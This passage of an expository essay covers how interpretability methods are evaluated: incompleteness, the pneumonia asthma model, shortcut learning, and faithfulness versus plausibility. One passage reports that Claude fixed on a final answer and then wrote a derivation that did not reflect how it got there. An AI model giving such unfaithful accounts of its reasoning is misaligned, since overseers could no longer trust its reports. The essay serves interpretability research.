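# How interpretability methods are evaluated, and the argument from incompleteness

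## Interpretability, explanations and the difficulty of checking them

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain a machine-learning model, or to present it, in terms a human understands. Researchers have developed many methods that produce explanations, such as lists of important inputs, diagrams of a network's inner workings and, more recently, full English sentences. But they have no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. This problem starts with how engineers build and test the models.

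### What a test score leaves out

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. In the most common setting, supervised learning, engineers collect examples of inputs x together with the correct outputs y (chest scans with their diagnoses, say), choose a measure of error ℓ, and let a computer adjust the parameters until the average error on the examples is small:

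average error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f(x) is the model's output for x, and n is the number of examples. The training objective is to make this quantity small. A model could achieve this by memorizing the examples, so engineers hold some of them out of training and compute the error again on those. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes the usual procedure, in which engineers randomly split one pool of examples and judge the model by the gap between its errors on the two parts.

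The formula uses only a model's outputs and the correct answers, so two models with the same outputs get the same score, even if they produce those outputs in very different ways. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that one model may rely on sound features of the input and the other on a brittle shortcut.

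Such shortcuts are common and are known as the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner's posture. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes work by Liu and colleagues, who classified recordings of speech by whether the speaker had Alzheimer's disease. Accuracy was close to 100% when the classifier received only the silent stretches of the recordings, so it could not have been using the patients' words. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) produced the effect deliberately by adding coughs to recordings of emotional speech, but only to the clips labelled "happy". On held-out clips, which also had coughs, the model's AUC for "happy" (the chance that a random happy clip gets a higher score than a random clip of another kind, with 0.5 for guessing) rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so the spoiled model looked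 better on the ordinary test. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that real test sets often share the accidental patterns of the training data, which keeps the score high until the model is deployed.

### Models people can read, and explanations added afterwards

One remedy is a model simple enough for a person to check directly. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by the rule

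score = 0.5 × income (in thousands) − 8 × number of late payments

and lends to anyone with 10 points or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and two late payments gets 20 − 16 = 4 points and no loan. Anyone can redo the sum, and anyone who thinks the rule unfair can point to the part they object to.

Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, retell the best-known case for models of this sort. In the 1990s researchers tried several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk. One model consisted of rules that a person could read, and the researchers saw from the rules that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. The data did contain this pattern, because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where most of them did well. A hospital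 that used the model to decide whom to admit would have withheld the care that had produced the pattern. Held-out patients from the same records had received the same care, so testing the model on them could not have exposed the problem.

But a model's readability depends as much on its size as on its type. Lipton's strictest criterion for transparency is that a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time. By that criterion, a deep decision tree or a linear model with many inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a readable weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether its other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

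How much accuracy a simple model loses depends on the task. Vaughan and Wallach cite work from criminal justice and health care in which simple models are nearly as accurate as complex ones, and a rule like the bank's may be enough there. Nobody can read a large language model the way they can read such a rule. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that these models learn their own strategies during training, that the strategies are encoded in the billions of computations a model performs for every word, and that the developers cannot decipher them.

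For opaque models, researchers apply a separate method to the finished model to obtain a post hoc explanation. Most such methods give local explanations. A local explanation concerns a single prediction, such as why one applicant got 4 points, whereas a global explanation, such as the bank's formula, covers the behaviour of the model as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim suppose that people need the two for different purposes. A scientist may want the general factors behind the formation of galaxies, while a rejected applicant wants the reason for one decision. A local explanation can fail to hold even for very similar inputs. Lipton remarks that changing one pixel of an image may yield quite a different saliency map, which highlights the regions that most affect the output.

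### The forms an explanation takes

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to one prediction. LIME, a widely used method, fits a small linear model to the opaque model's behaviour near one input and uses the linear model's weights as the importances. SHAP, the main alternative, divides the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It measures each contribution against a baseline. If the bank's average applicant has an income of 50 and one late payment, which gives 17 points, the rejected applicant is 13 points below average, and the attribution is −5 for income and −8 for late payments. Vaughan and Wallach also describe counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would have altered the outcome. For example, with one fewer late payment, this applicant would have scored 12 points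 and received the loan.

A rationale is a selection from the input, offered as the basis for a model's prediction. If a model classifies a long hotel review as negative, the rationale might be the words "the whole room smelled of damp". Some models, including one that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola published in 2016, select the rationale first and then predict from those words alone.

Neither kind shows what happens inside the model. A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that serve as input to the next. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to describe the steps between input and output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The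 researchers traced a route through the network on which activity for "Dallas" promotes activity for "Texas", which together with activity for "capital" promotes "Austin". To test this route, they suppressed the "Texas" activity and switched on the activity they had found for "California" with another prompt. The model then output "Sacramento".

A false explanation would probably have failed at that point, so this one is much stronger than a diagram that merely looks right. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that it is still partial. The model also uses a more direct shortcut to the answer alongside the two steps. They traced the route in a more readable substitute for the model, which copies the original imperfectly, and the method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

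Descriptions of mechanisms need parts to describe, and single neurons make poor parts because most respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding better ones. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₘφₘ

where the φ are the directions, the α are their strengths for this input, and a penalty in training keeps nearly all the α at zero. Researchers call the directions features as well, a second sense of the word that has nothing to do with income or late payments. The names come later. A person, or another language model, looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and writes down what they have in common; if they all contain "navy", "azure" or "cobalt", the label will be something like "shades of blue". Šekrst and Geld (2026),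 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, draw attention to what this order of work implies. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and nothing else, so whether people can read the features is left to luck. And the usual check on a label, how well it predicts when the feature will be active on further text, cannot separate what the feature represents from something that merely tends to accompany it. If the blue passages were all about paint, "paint" would pass as well.

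Finally, an explanation may be a sentence in plain language. Language models give reasons for their answers when asked, and newer methods describe the model's activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapted two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. For an activation at the line break of a rhyming couplet, the description mentioned an intention to end the next line on "rabbit".

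### No answer key

Such a description is hard to check. Researchers can test a diagnosis model against the correct diagnoses, but to test an explanation they would need to know the model's actual reasons, which the explanation was supposed to supply.

The phrase "ground truth" can mislead here because it can refer to two different things. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the features responsible for the label in the world from the features that influence the model. In the emotional speech recordings, a clip is presumably happy because of the speaker's voice, but the spoiled model was designed to be influenced largely by the cough. A correct explanation of that model has to point to the cough, and a listener who understands emotion but doesn't know about the coughs would be inclined to mark it wrong. The researchers knew what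 influenced this model because they had planted the shortcut themselves. Researchers usually don't know this about a model trained on real data, and much of the research on evaluation consists of ways to work around that problem.

Comparing methods with one another is not an adequate check either, because their results rarely agree. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a single prediction can have many contradictory explanations, and Barez and colleagues report the same of attribution methods. Some of this disagreement is error, but some would remain even if we knew everything about the model. The bank's applicant lost 5 points through income when compared with the average applicant, but gained 20 when compared with an applicant who had no income and no late payments. Both figures are arithmetically correct,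 although one implies that income hurt the applicant and the other that it helped. An attribution can therefore be right or wrong only relative to a stated question, and different methods often rely on different, unstated questions.

An explanation can make sense without reflecting the model's reasons, so a reader's judgment is not enough to check it. Researchers call an explanation's accuracy about the model its faithfulness and its power to convince its plausibility. Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model learned to choose actions in a game while a second learned to put the strategy into words. The second model was trained to match explanations that human players had given. Its sentences could be plausible, but nothing in the training tied them to why the first model acted. Text that a model writes about its own work has a similar weakness. In a mathematics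 example from Anthropic's post, Claude settled on the final number first and then produced steps leading to it, but a reader would have seen an ordinary derivation. Šekrst and Geld argue that even the rebuilding test for descriptions of activations falls short, since a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

### The field in 2016 and 2017

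In *Mythos*, Lipton reviewed the literature to find out what people wanted when they asked for interpretable models. He found that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the word, and that the reasons they gave for wanting interpretability were diverse and sometimes conflicting. Some researchers wanted to be able to trust models. Others hoped that a model of medical data would suggest causes, as an association between smoking and lung cancer once did, or worried about how a model would perform once conditions changed. Some wanted to give human decision-makers more information than a bare output, and a growing number wanted assurance that decisions about bail, credit or jobs were fair.

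People mean different things when they ask for interpretability. Lipton observed that if trust means confidence that a model performs well, a demonstrably accurate model already warrants it and interpretability adds nothing. A hospital that gives up accuracy for a model its doctors can follow may win their trust but harm their patients. The claim that people are interpretable because they can give reasons also conflicts with defining interpretability as transparency, since nobody can inspect the workings of a brain. Lipton was wary of post hoc explanations too. Developers who tune them until users are satisfied may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are misleading but persuasive. He compared these developers to admissions officers whose talk of "leadership" conceals discrimination. European law was then about to give people some right to an explanation of automated decisions,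 and Lipton noted that nobody had settled how to prove such an explanation correct and not "merely appeasing". A year later, in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) complained that sometimes the only evidence of interpretability offered was an attractive picture.

Doshi-Velez and Kim criticized how researchers evaluate interpretability. They counted more than 20,000 publications on interpretability in five years and saw two common approaches. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in some application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules or linear models with few terms, and then competed to build the most accurate model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that both approaches rest on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

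They saw some value in these intuitions, because they come from people, who are also the audience, and because the favoured models do look reasonable. But intuition cannot settle whether all short rule lists are equally interpretable, how a model that uses few features compares with one that reasons from a few typical cases, or whether a doctor at a bedside and a scientist with a week to spare have the same needs. Barez and colleagues, surveying the field now that its tools are far more powerful, find that researchers still often validate methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous tests.

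Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability depends on the word "explain", and they conceded that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", in psychology as well as in computer science. They proposed letting experiments supply working definitions, but without an independent account of what an explanation is, a badly chosen test will redefine the term without anyone noticing. Choosing a test requires knowing what the explanation is for, so they asked when anyone needs one. They answered that the need arises from incompleteness, a gap between the goal people really have and the version of it they give the computer.

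## The argument from incompleteness to unquantified bias

Doshi-Velez and Kim's first premise is that people cannot fully specify some of the goals they have for a system besides accuracy, such as safety and freedom from discrimination. Nobody can list every test a partly self-driving car must pass to count as safe, or every hidden correlation that might make a credit score discriminatory.

Engineers, however, have to write something out for a computer, so they give it a problem formalization, meaning the data, objective, constraints and tests that stand in for the real goal. If they leave something out, training cannot optimize for it and tests cannot detect failures related to it. Tests would reveal a gap that affected only training, but the training objective and the tests usually come from the same formalization.

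Doshi-Velez and Kim's next premise is that incompleteness causes a different kind of error from uncertainty. When several sensors track a missile, the combined estimate of its position is uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and take that into account. Small datasets and limited sensors cause this kind of error, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call quantified variance. A gap in the formalization instead produces "some kind of unquantified bias", a systematic error whose size cannot be determined from the available data.

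The conclusion is only that explanations are one way among others to make the effects of such gaps visible. Someone who sees how a model arrives at its outputs can compare this with what they know about the real goal, including the parts nobody wrote down. Doshi-Velez and Kim take the idea from the psychologist Frank Keil and colleagues, who wrote in 2004 that explanations "may highlight an incompleteness".

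### Five scenarios and two exemptions

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five scenarios, each incomplete in a different way. In science, the goal is knowledge, but nobody can state completely what knowledge is, so scientists ask for explanations that they can turn into knowledge. In safety, engineers lack a full list of the situations in which a complex system might fail. They may be unable to compute the output for every possible input, or to flag every undesirable output. In ethics, a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to encode, and a system that protects certain groups may still have biases nobody considered beforehand. Their example is word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Nobody built them to reflect gender stereotypes, and people noticed only afterwards that they did.

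Objectives can also be mismatched, so that the computer optimizes a stand-in for the goal. A clinical system might pick the treatment that best controls cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking it. Finally, two well-defined goals may compete, as privacy and accurate prediction do. People may not know exactly how much of one they must give up for the other, and may have to decide case by case.

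"Unquantified bias" describes the problem well for safety, ethics and mismatched objectives. It fits science less well, because a model of galaxy formation could make no errors and still teach an astronomer nothing. When goals compete, engineers may have measured both quantities precisely and only need to decide how to trade one off against the other. Explanations might help in these cases too, but not by exposing a hidden error.

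Doshi-Velez and Kim also name two cases in which people need no explanation. In the first, unacceptable results have no significant consequences. In the second, people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. The exemption for low stakes depends on someone judging the stakes correctly. A system that showed advertisements for well-paid jobs mostly to men would look harmless to anyone who only counted clicks. The exemption for validated systems is a larger concession, because it allows testing to replace explanation even where lives are at risk. Critics of the argument have built on much the same idea.

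### The pneumonia model

The standard example of such a gap is the pneumonia model that associated asthma with a lower risk of death. According to *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*, an early paper from the project, the aim was to find patients for whom treatment outside hospital was "appropriate and safe". That depended on what would happen to a patient at home, but the training records showed what had happened to patients under whatever care they received.

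*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier work in which neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. The asthma rule came from a different, less accurate system that learned readable rules. Nobody saw the rule in the networks, but the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it too.

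They knew several ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without the asthmatic patients, but abandoned the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care, and a network might have learned from this that pregnancy lowers risk. They used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same pattern about asthma but let them change the weight on asthma by hand.

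The cause of the pattern is less certain than most retellings suggest. Caruana and colleagues state as fact that asthmatics usually went straight to intensive care. But Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the project's doctors judged the rule "probably" a true pattern. They said that hospitals had probably admitted most asthmatics at once, and that asthmatics probably notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. Caruana mentions no check of this informed conjecture against treatment records.

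*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, the project's 1997 comparison of eight methods, scored each model on its errors among the patients it predicted would survive. That measure was reasonable for choosing between hospital and home care, but it could not expose the asthma problem.

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) states the missing assumption. The paper used data on another 2,287 patients to estimate what hospitals would save by letting a neural network decide whom to admit. Of 686 test patients, the network would have sent 394 home, five of whom (1.3%) had died or suffered another dire outcome, such as a severe complication. Doctors had actually treated 280 at home, five of whom (1.8%) had dire outcomes. The paper estimated that the reduction in admissions would save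 about $1.5 billion a year across American emergency departments. This estimate assumes that every patient the network would send home would have had the same outcome there, including those who had actually been treated in hospital.

The asthmatics are thought to break this assumption. So people who work with a formalization may know well that it has a gap. Cooper and colleagues considered the gap in theirs tolerable because the network recommended home treatment only for patients at very low risk and took many other facts about them into account. They still had no measurement of the error the gap might cause.

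### The problem is incomplete, not the model

Caruana points out that an insurer predicting pneumonia deaths to decide how much money to set aside should want a model that gives asthmatics a low risk, because their risk is low under present care. The same model is therefore right for the insurer but dangerous for a hospital deciding whom to admit.

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) is unclear on this point. It correctly reports that Doshi-Velez and Kim see a need for interpretability where a problem formulation is incomplete, but in the next sentence it describes the subject as "the incompleteness criteria of models". That wording suggests that engineers could find the gap by inspecting the model and close it there.

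The confusion arises easily because Gilpin and colleagues also use "completeness" to mean how accurately an explanation describes a system's operation. In this sense, disclosing all of a neural network's parameters and operations explains it completely. But a full disclosure of the pneumonia network would not show that asthmatics had received special care.

### Why more data does not help

This error differs from ordinary uncertainty, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the records include 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, all of whom received intensive care. Of these, 5% died, but 20% would have died without that care. A model trained on these records learns a risk of 5%, with a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore about ±1.4 points, which excludes the 20% risk without intensive care. If a hospital admits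 only patients with a predicted risk above 10%, it will send patients like these home, and 150 more of every 1,000 will die than if they had received intensive care.

With records of 100,000 such patients, the interval shrinks to about ±0.14 points, but the estimate stays at 5%. Statisticians describe the situation with an identity:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

The error is the distance between the estimate and the quantity people want to know. Variance measures how much the estimate would change from one sample of patients to another, and bias is the distance between its average over many samples and the wanted quantity. In squared percentage points, the invented example gives:

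| Asthma patients in the records | 95% interval | Variance | Bias² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±1.4 points | 0.475 | 225 | 225.475 |
| 100,000 | ±0.14 points | 0.005 | 225 | 225.005 |

A hundred times as much data removes almost all of the variance but none of the bias. Calculating the bias requires the 20% figure, which cannot be obtained from the records because every asthmatic in them received intensive care. An analyst with only the records would take 5% as the true value and find no bias, which would be correct for the insurer.

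The harm also depends on the risk threshold the hospital uses to send patients home. If it sent home only patients with a risk of about 1% or less, close to the level Cooper and colleagues had in mind, the asthmatics would stay in hospital despite the error. A low threshold protects patients unless their past care was good enough to push their recorded risk below it.

### What a reader must already know

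In the readable rule, asthma lowers the risk of death, but the rule contains nothing about care. Caruana believes that nobody needs a medical background to question it. But the reader must at least believe that asthma is bad for someone with pneumonia. To identify the fault, the reader must also suspect that asthmatics received special treatment and know that the hospital will use the model to decide who gets that treatment. The insurer's analyst could read the same rule and rightly leave it unchanged.

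The gap was also easier to notice because the rule pointed in the wrong direction. An explanation exposes a gap only if the gap produces something that looks odd to the reader. If intensive care had instead reduced the asthmatics' risk from 20% to 12%, and the average patient's risk were 11%, the model would have learned that asthma raises the risk slightly. Most readers would have found this sensible, even though the model understated the risk to asthmatics at home by 8 points.

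The readable rules of the 1990s did not reveal everything either. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate readable model to data on 14,199 patients from the same project. The model adds up one curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. It assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these last two groups, like the asthma patients, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but they call for further investigation. Caruana writes that the old rule system had learned no rule about chest pain, so nobody at the time knew to ask about it.

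The same curves also exposed a gap in the data that nobody seems to have been looking for. Strangely, the heart rate curve showed no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers checked the data and found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Apparently someone had coded all normal rates as zero, the value that 91% of patients had. This is good evidence that explanations can reveal unsuspected problems, at least to experts willing to go back to the data.

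### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) offers broader evidence than the pneumonia model that held-out scores leave important behaviour undetermined. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use.

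One of their examples is the standard model of an epidemic, in which infected people infect others at a rate β and recover at a rate γ. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows in proportion to e^((β − γ)t), where t is time. We can therefore estimate β − γ from early case counts, but not β and γ separately. As an illustration, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day produce the same early curve as β = 0.6 and γ = 0.4. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and about 6% in the second.

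D'Amour and colleagues then trained networks that differed only in their random seed, which fixes the arbitrary choices made during training. Image classifiers with almost identical accuracy on the standard test varied much more in accuracy on corrupted images, such as pixelated ones. Networks that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

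These results support the premise that an incomplete formalization blocks evaluation, since the ordinary score could not separate the better models from the worse ones. But the differences between seeds are variance, and the ordinary score did not quantify them. A bias can also be known exactly, as with a scale that always reads two kilograms too high. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore oversimplify when they pair variance with "quantified" and bias with "unquantified", though their argument only requires the problem to be unquantified. D'Amour and colleagues also found these differences by using new test data, without explaining any of the networks.

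Later findings are mixed. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy on the original test closely predicts accuracy on new data for many models and many changes of data, although the relation was weaker in some cases, including a set of tissue images. Equal scores may thus be a better guide than the seed experiments suggest. But *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) cites a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee of models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many had high accuracy but relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

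### Measuring the bias instead

An unquantified bias may still be quantifiable. If some asthmatics had gone without intensive care, and the records showed which ones, a statistician could compare the two groups after allowing for other differences between them. In the invented example, all the asthmatics received intensive care, so a record of treatment would show only that no comparison was possible. The missing 20% would have to come from other hospitals or from a trial.

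Some philosophers conclude that medicine should demand evidence that models are reliable rather than explanations of their outputs. Grote calls this position reliabilism and credits Alex John London with first stating it in 2019. Doctors use many drugs whose mechanisms are poorly understood because there is evidence that they work. London would hold models to the same standard, preferably by testing them in randomized trials. He adds that medical knowledge of causes is so incomplete that causal explanations of a model's output often mislead. This is a direct objection to Doshi-Velez and Kim, because the background knowledge they rely on to expose gaps in the formalization is also incomplete. Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a related view, which bases trust on validation, robustness checks, a record of past use and expert knowledge.

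Grote agrees that models should be judged by what happens to patients, but doubts that trial results carry over to new settings as well for models as they do for drugs. A model may fail at another hospital in the same city if the patients or the equipment differ. One that had outperformed eye specialists during development could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand, where the lighting was poor. Good average performance also doesn't show whether the model is right about a particular patient.

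Trials also have practical limits. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomizing patients' care just to obtain better data is usually unethical. Still, Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients in which giving doctors a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources, apparently without harming patients.

A trial of that size would probably reveal the asthma error only if someone examined the asthmatics separately. Suppose that half the patients are treated on the model's advice, that 5% of all patients have asthma, and that the death rates are those of the invented example. Each half then has about 870 patients, about 44 of them asthmatic. Sending the asthmatics home raises their death rate by 15 points but the whole group's by only 0.75 points. If about 10% of patients die, the standard error of the difference between the groups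 is about 1.4 points, so the overall result would probably look normal. Among the asthmatics alone, the difference would be about two standard errors, which is enough to attract notice. A readable rule could give the researchers a reason to check the asthmatics separately, and the trial could then measure the effect.

Because Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt validated systems, they agree with London in principle but disagree about how often validation is good enough.

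### When the explanation is wrong

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that people need to understand models that affect lives, but denies that post hoc explanations provide this understanding. Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. Rudin argues that a perfect imitation could replace the original, so if the original is still needed, the explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users who cannot tell when it is wrong cannot trust it.

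An imitation can also match a model's outputs for different reasons than the model's own. American courts use a proprietary model called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica, a news organization, built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use no information about race beyond what age and criminal history carry, since both are correlated with race. If so, the linear model misidentified the source of the racial disparity in COMPAS's scores.

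Rudin's argument is sound for imitations presented as covering every case, but an explanation can be partial without being false. The statement "For most of these patients, changing the asthma entry from no to yes lowers the predicted risk" describes only a small part of the network's behavior, and anyone with access to the network can check it. The accuracy people need also depends on how they use the explanation. An explanation that is wrong a tenth of the time cannot establish that a model has no faults, but it may be accurate enough to suggest what to investigate. The asthma rule came from another model, so it did not explain the neural networks, but it still gave the researchers a good reason not to use the networks.

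Rudin's remedy is to use transparent models from the start, and an omission in COMPAS supports both this remedy and the argument from incompleteness. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. With a transparent model, they could see the omission in the list of inputs without first being surprised by a prediction.

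### When the explanation hides the gap

Even an accurate explanation may leave people believing that they understand more than they do. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. The drop was smaller or absent for knowledge of facts, procedures and film plots.

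Keil also remarked that explanations may highlight an incompleteness, and the two ideas are compatible. In the experiment, people discovered the gaps in their knowledge by trying to produce an explanation themselves. A doctor who receives a finished explanation from a computer does not have to do this. A chart that ranks age, asthma and heart rate by importance may make the doctor feel that they understand, without prompting them to ask how the three combine or what treatment the patients in the data received. Gilpin and colleagues cite a related warning from Herman that people's judgments of explanations favour simple descriptions.

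The illusion concerned people's understanding of household devices, so it gives a reason to doubt machine explanations but doesn't measure their effect. Researchers have since looked for that effect directly, in clinicians' decisions and in models with planted flaws.

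## Criteria for a good explanation and three levels of testing

Before researchers can test an explanation, they have to decide what would make it a good one. The bank that scores loan applicants shows why this is difficult. Suppose it changes its rule and subtracts 6 points from anyone living in certain postcodes, where earlier borrowers often failed to repay:

score = 0.5 × income (in thousands) − 8 × number of late payments − 6 (in listed postcodes)

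An applicant in a listed postcode has an income of 40 and one late payment, which gives 20 − 8 − 6 = 6 points. The bank still requires 10, so it refuses the loan. Under the old rule the applicant would have had 12 points and received it. The bank could explain the refusal in any of these ways:

- the whole formula, with the applicant's figures filled in
- "You had a late payment."
- "You live in a listed postcode."
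- "With an income of 48, you would have received the loan."
- "Your income is too irregular."

The remark about irregular income is false, because the formula contains nothing about regularity. The other four explanations are true, but which is best depends on the criterion.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse faithfulness, how accurately an explanation describes the model, with plausibility, how convincing it is. A self-employed applicant might accept the remark about irregular income, although it is unfaithful. The postcode explanation is faithful, but the applicant may struggle to believe that a bank would judge them by their address. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. If the explanation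 is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will mistake it for the model's reasoning, which may be worse than having no explanation.

They conclude that people's opinions should not be used to test faithfulness. Anyone who could recognize the model's real reasons would not need the explanation. Asking people to mark the correct reasons in advance does not help either, because they will mark what the model ought to use, as a listener would with the recordings that contained coughs. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, cite work by Adebayo and colleagues in which some saliency maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using the model. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird may take it as evidence that the model recognized the bird by its shape.

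An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

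Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that are supposed to be readable by design. Many language models use attention weights, which set how much the processing of one word draws on each of the others. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness. This qualifies Rudin's advice to use transparent models from the start. The bank's formula needs no such test because it is the whole computation, but the transparency of more elaborate designs has to be tested.

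Most tests of faithfulness, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, rest on one of three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently must then be unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations should then stay much the same when a small change to the input leaves the output alone.
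- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Deleting the parts that an explanation ranks highest should then change the output.

None of these assumptions holds in general. A program can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, or it can compute 100 × 101 / 2. The two procedures differ but give the same output, so a method that describes them differently is correct. The bank's formula satisfies the independence assumption, but a model that penalized late payments only when income was low would violate it. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumptions because researchers rely on them, and leave open whether the assumptions are valid.

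Like Rudin, Jacovi and Goldberg expect any simplified explanation to be wrong somewhere. Cases in which a given method fails are therefore easy to find, and they consider such refutations unproductive. Rudin rejects post hoc explanations, but Jacovi and Goldberg want to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, so that people can tell when it is faithful enough to use.

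### Completeness, simulatability and twelve properties

Faithful explanations also differ in how much they cover. Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation complete if it describes the system accurately, and they see a trade-off between completeness and ease of understanding. The bank's three-term formula is both complete and easy to read. A formula with 300 terms would be just as complete, but few applicants could use it. Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to judge a method on the whole range of its explanations, from the simplest to the most complete. They consider it unethical to tune an explanation so that it hides undesirable features of the model. If the bank left out the postcode, its explanation would be shorter and more plausible but would omit the term a regulator would most want to see.

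Simulatability is how well a person who has the explanation can predict the model's output. With the formula, anyone can work out the result for any applicant. Someone who has read only "You had a late payment" would probably expect the bank to refuse another person with the same income and one late payment. If that person lives in an unlisted postcode, they have 12 points and get the loan. Counterfactual simulatability concerns predictions about altered inputs. The explanation about an income of 48 settles one such question exactly, but it is no help in predicting what would have happened without the late payment. (The applicant would have had 14 points and received the loan.)

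Murdoch and colleagues proposed a shorter list in 2019: predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevance. Descriptive accuracy is close to faithfulness, and relevance depends on the audience and the problem it wants to solve. Predictive accuracy is a property of the model, and it matters most when people want to learn about the world. If the bank's formula predicts repayment badly, people learn little about borrowers even from a perfect explanation of it.

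Nauta and colleagues give the most detailed list, which groups the properties that earlier authors had asked for into twelve. The table applies the twelve to the loan.

| Property | What it asks | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the explanation true of the model? | "Your income is too irregular" fails |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | The formula covers all of it, the late payment only part |
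| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Running the method twice gives the same reasons |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | An income of 40.1 does not lead to quite different reasons |
| Contrastivity | Why this outcome and not another? | "With an income of 48, you would have received the loan" |
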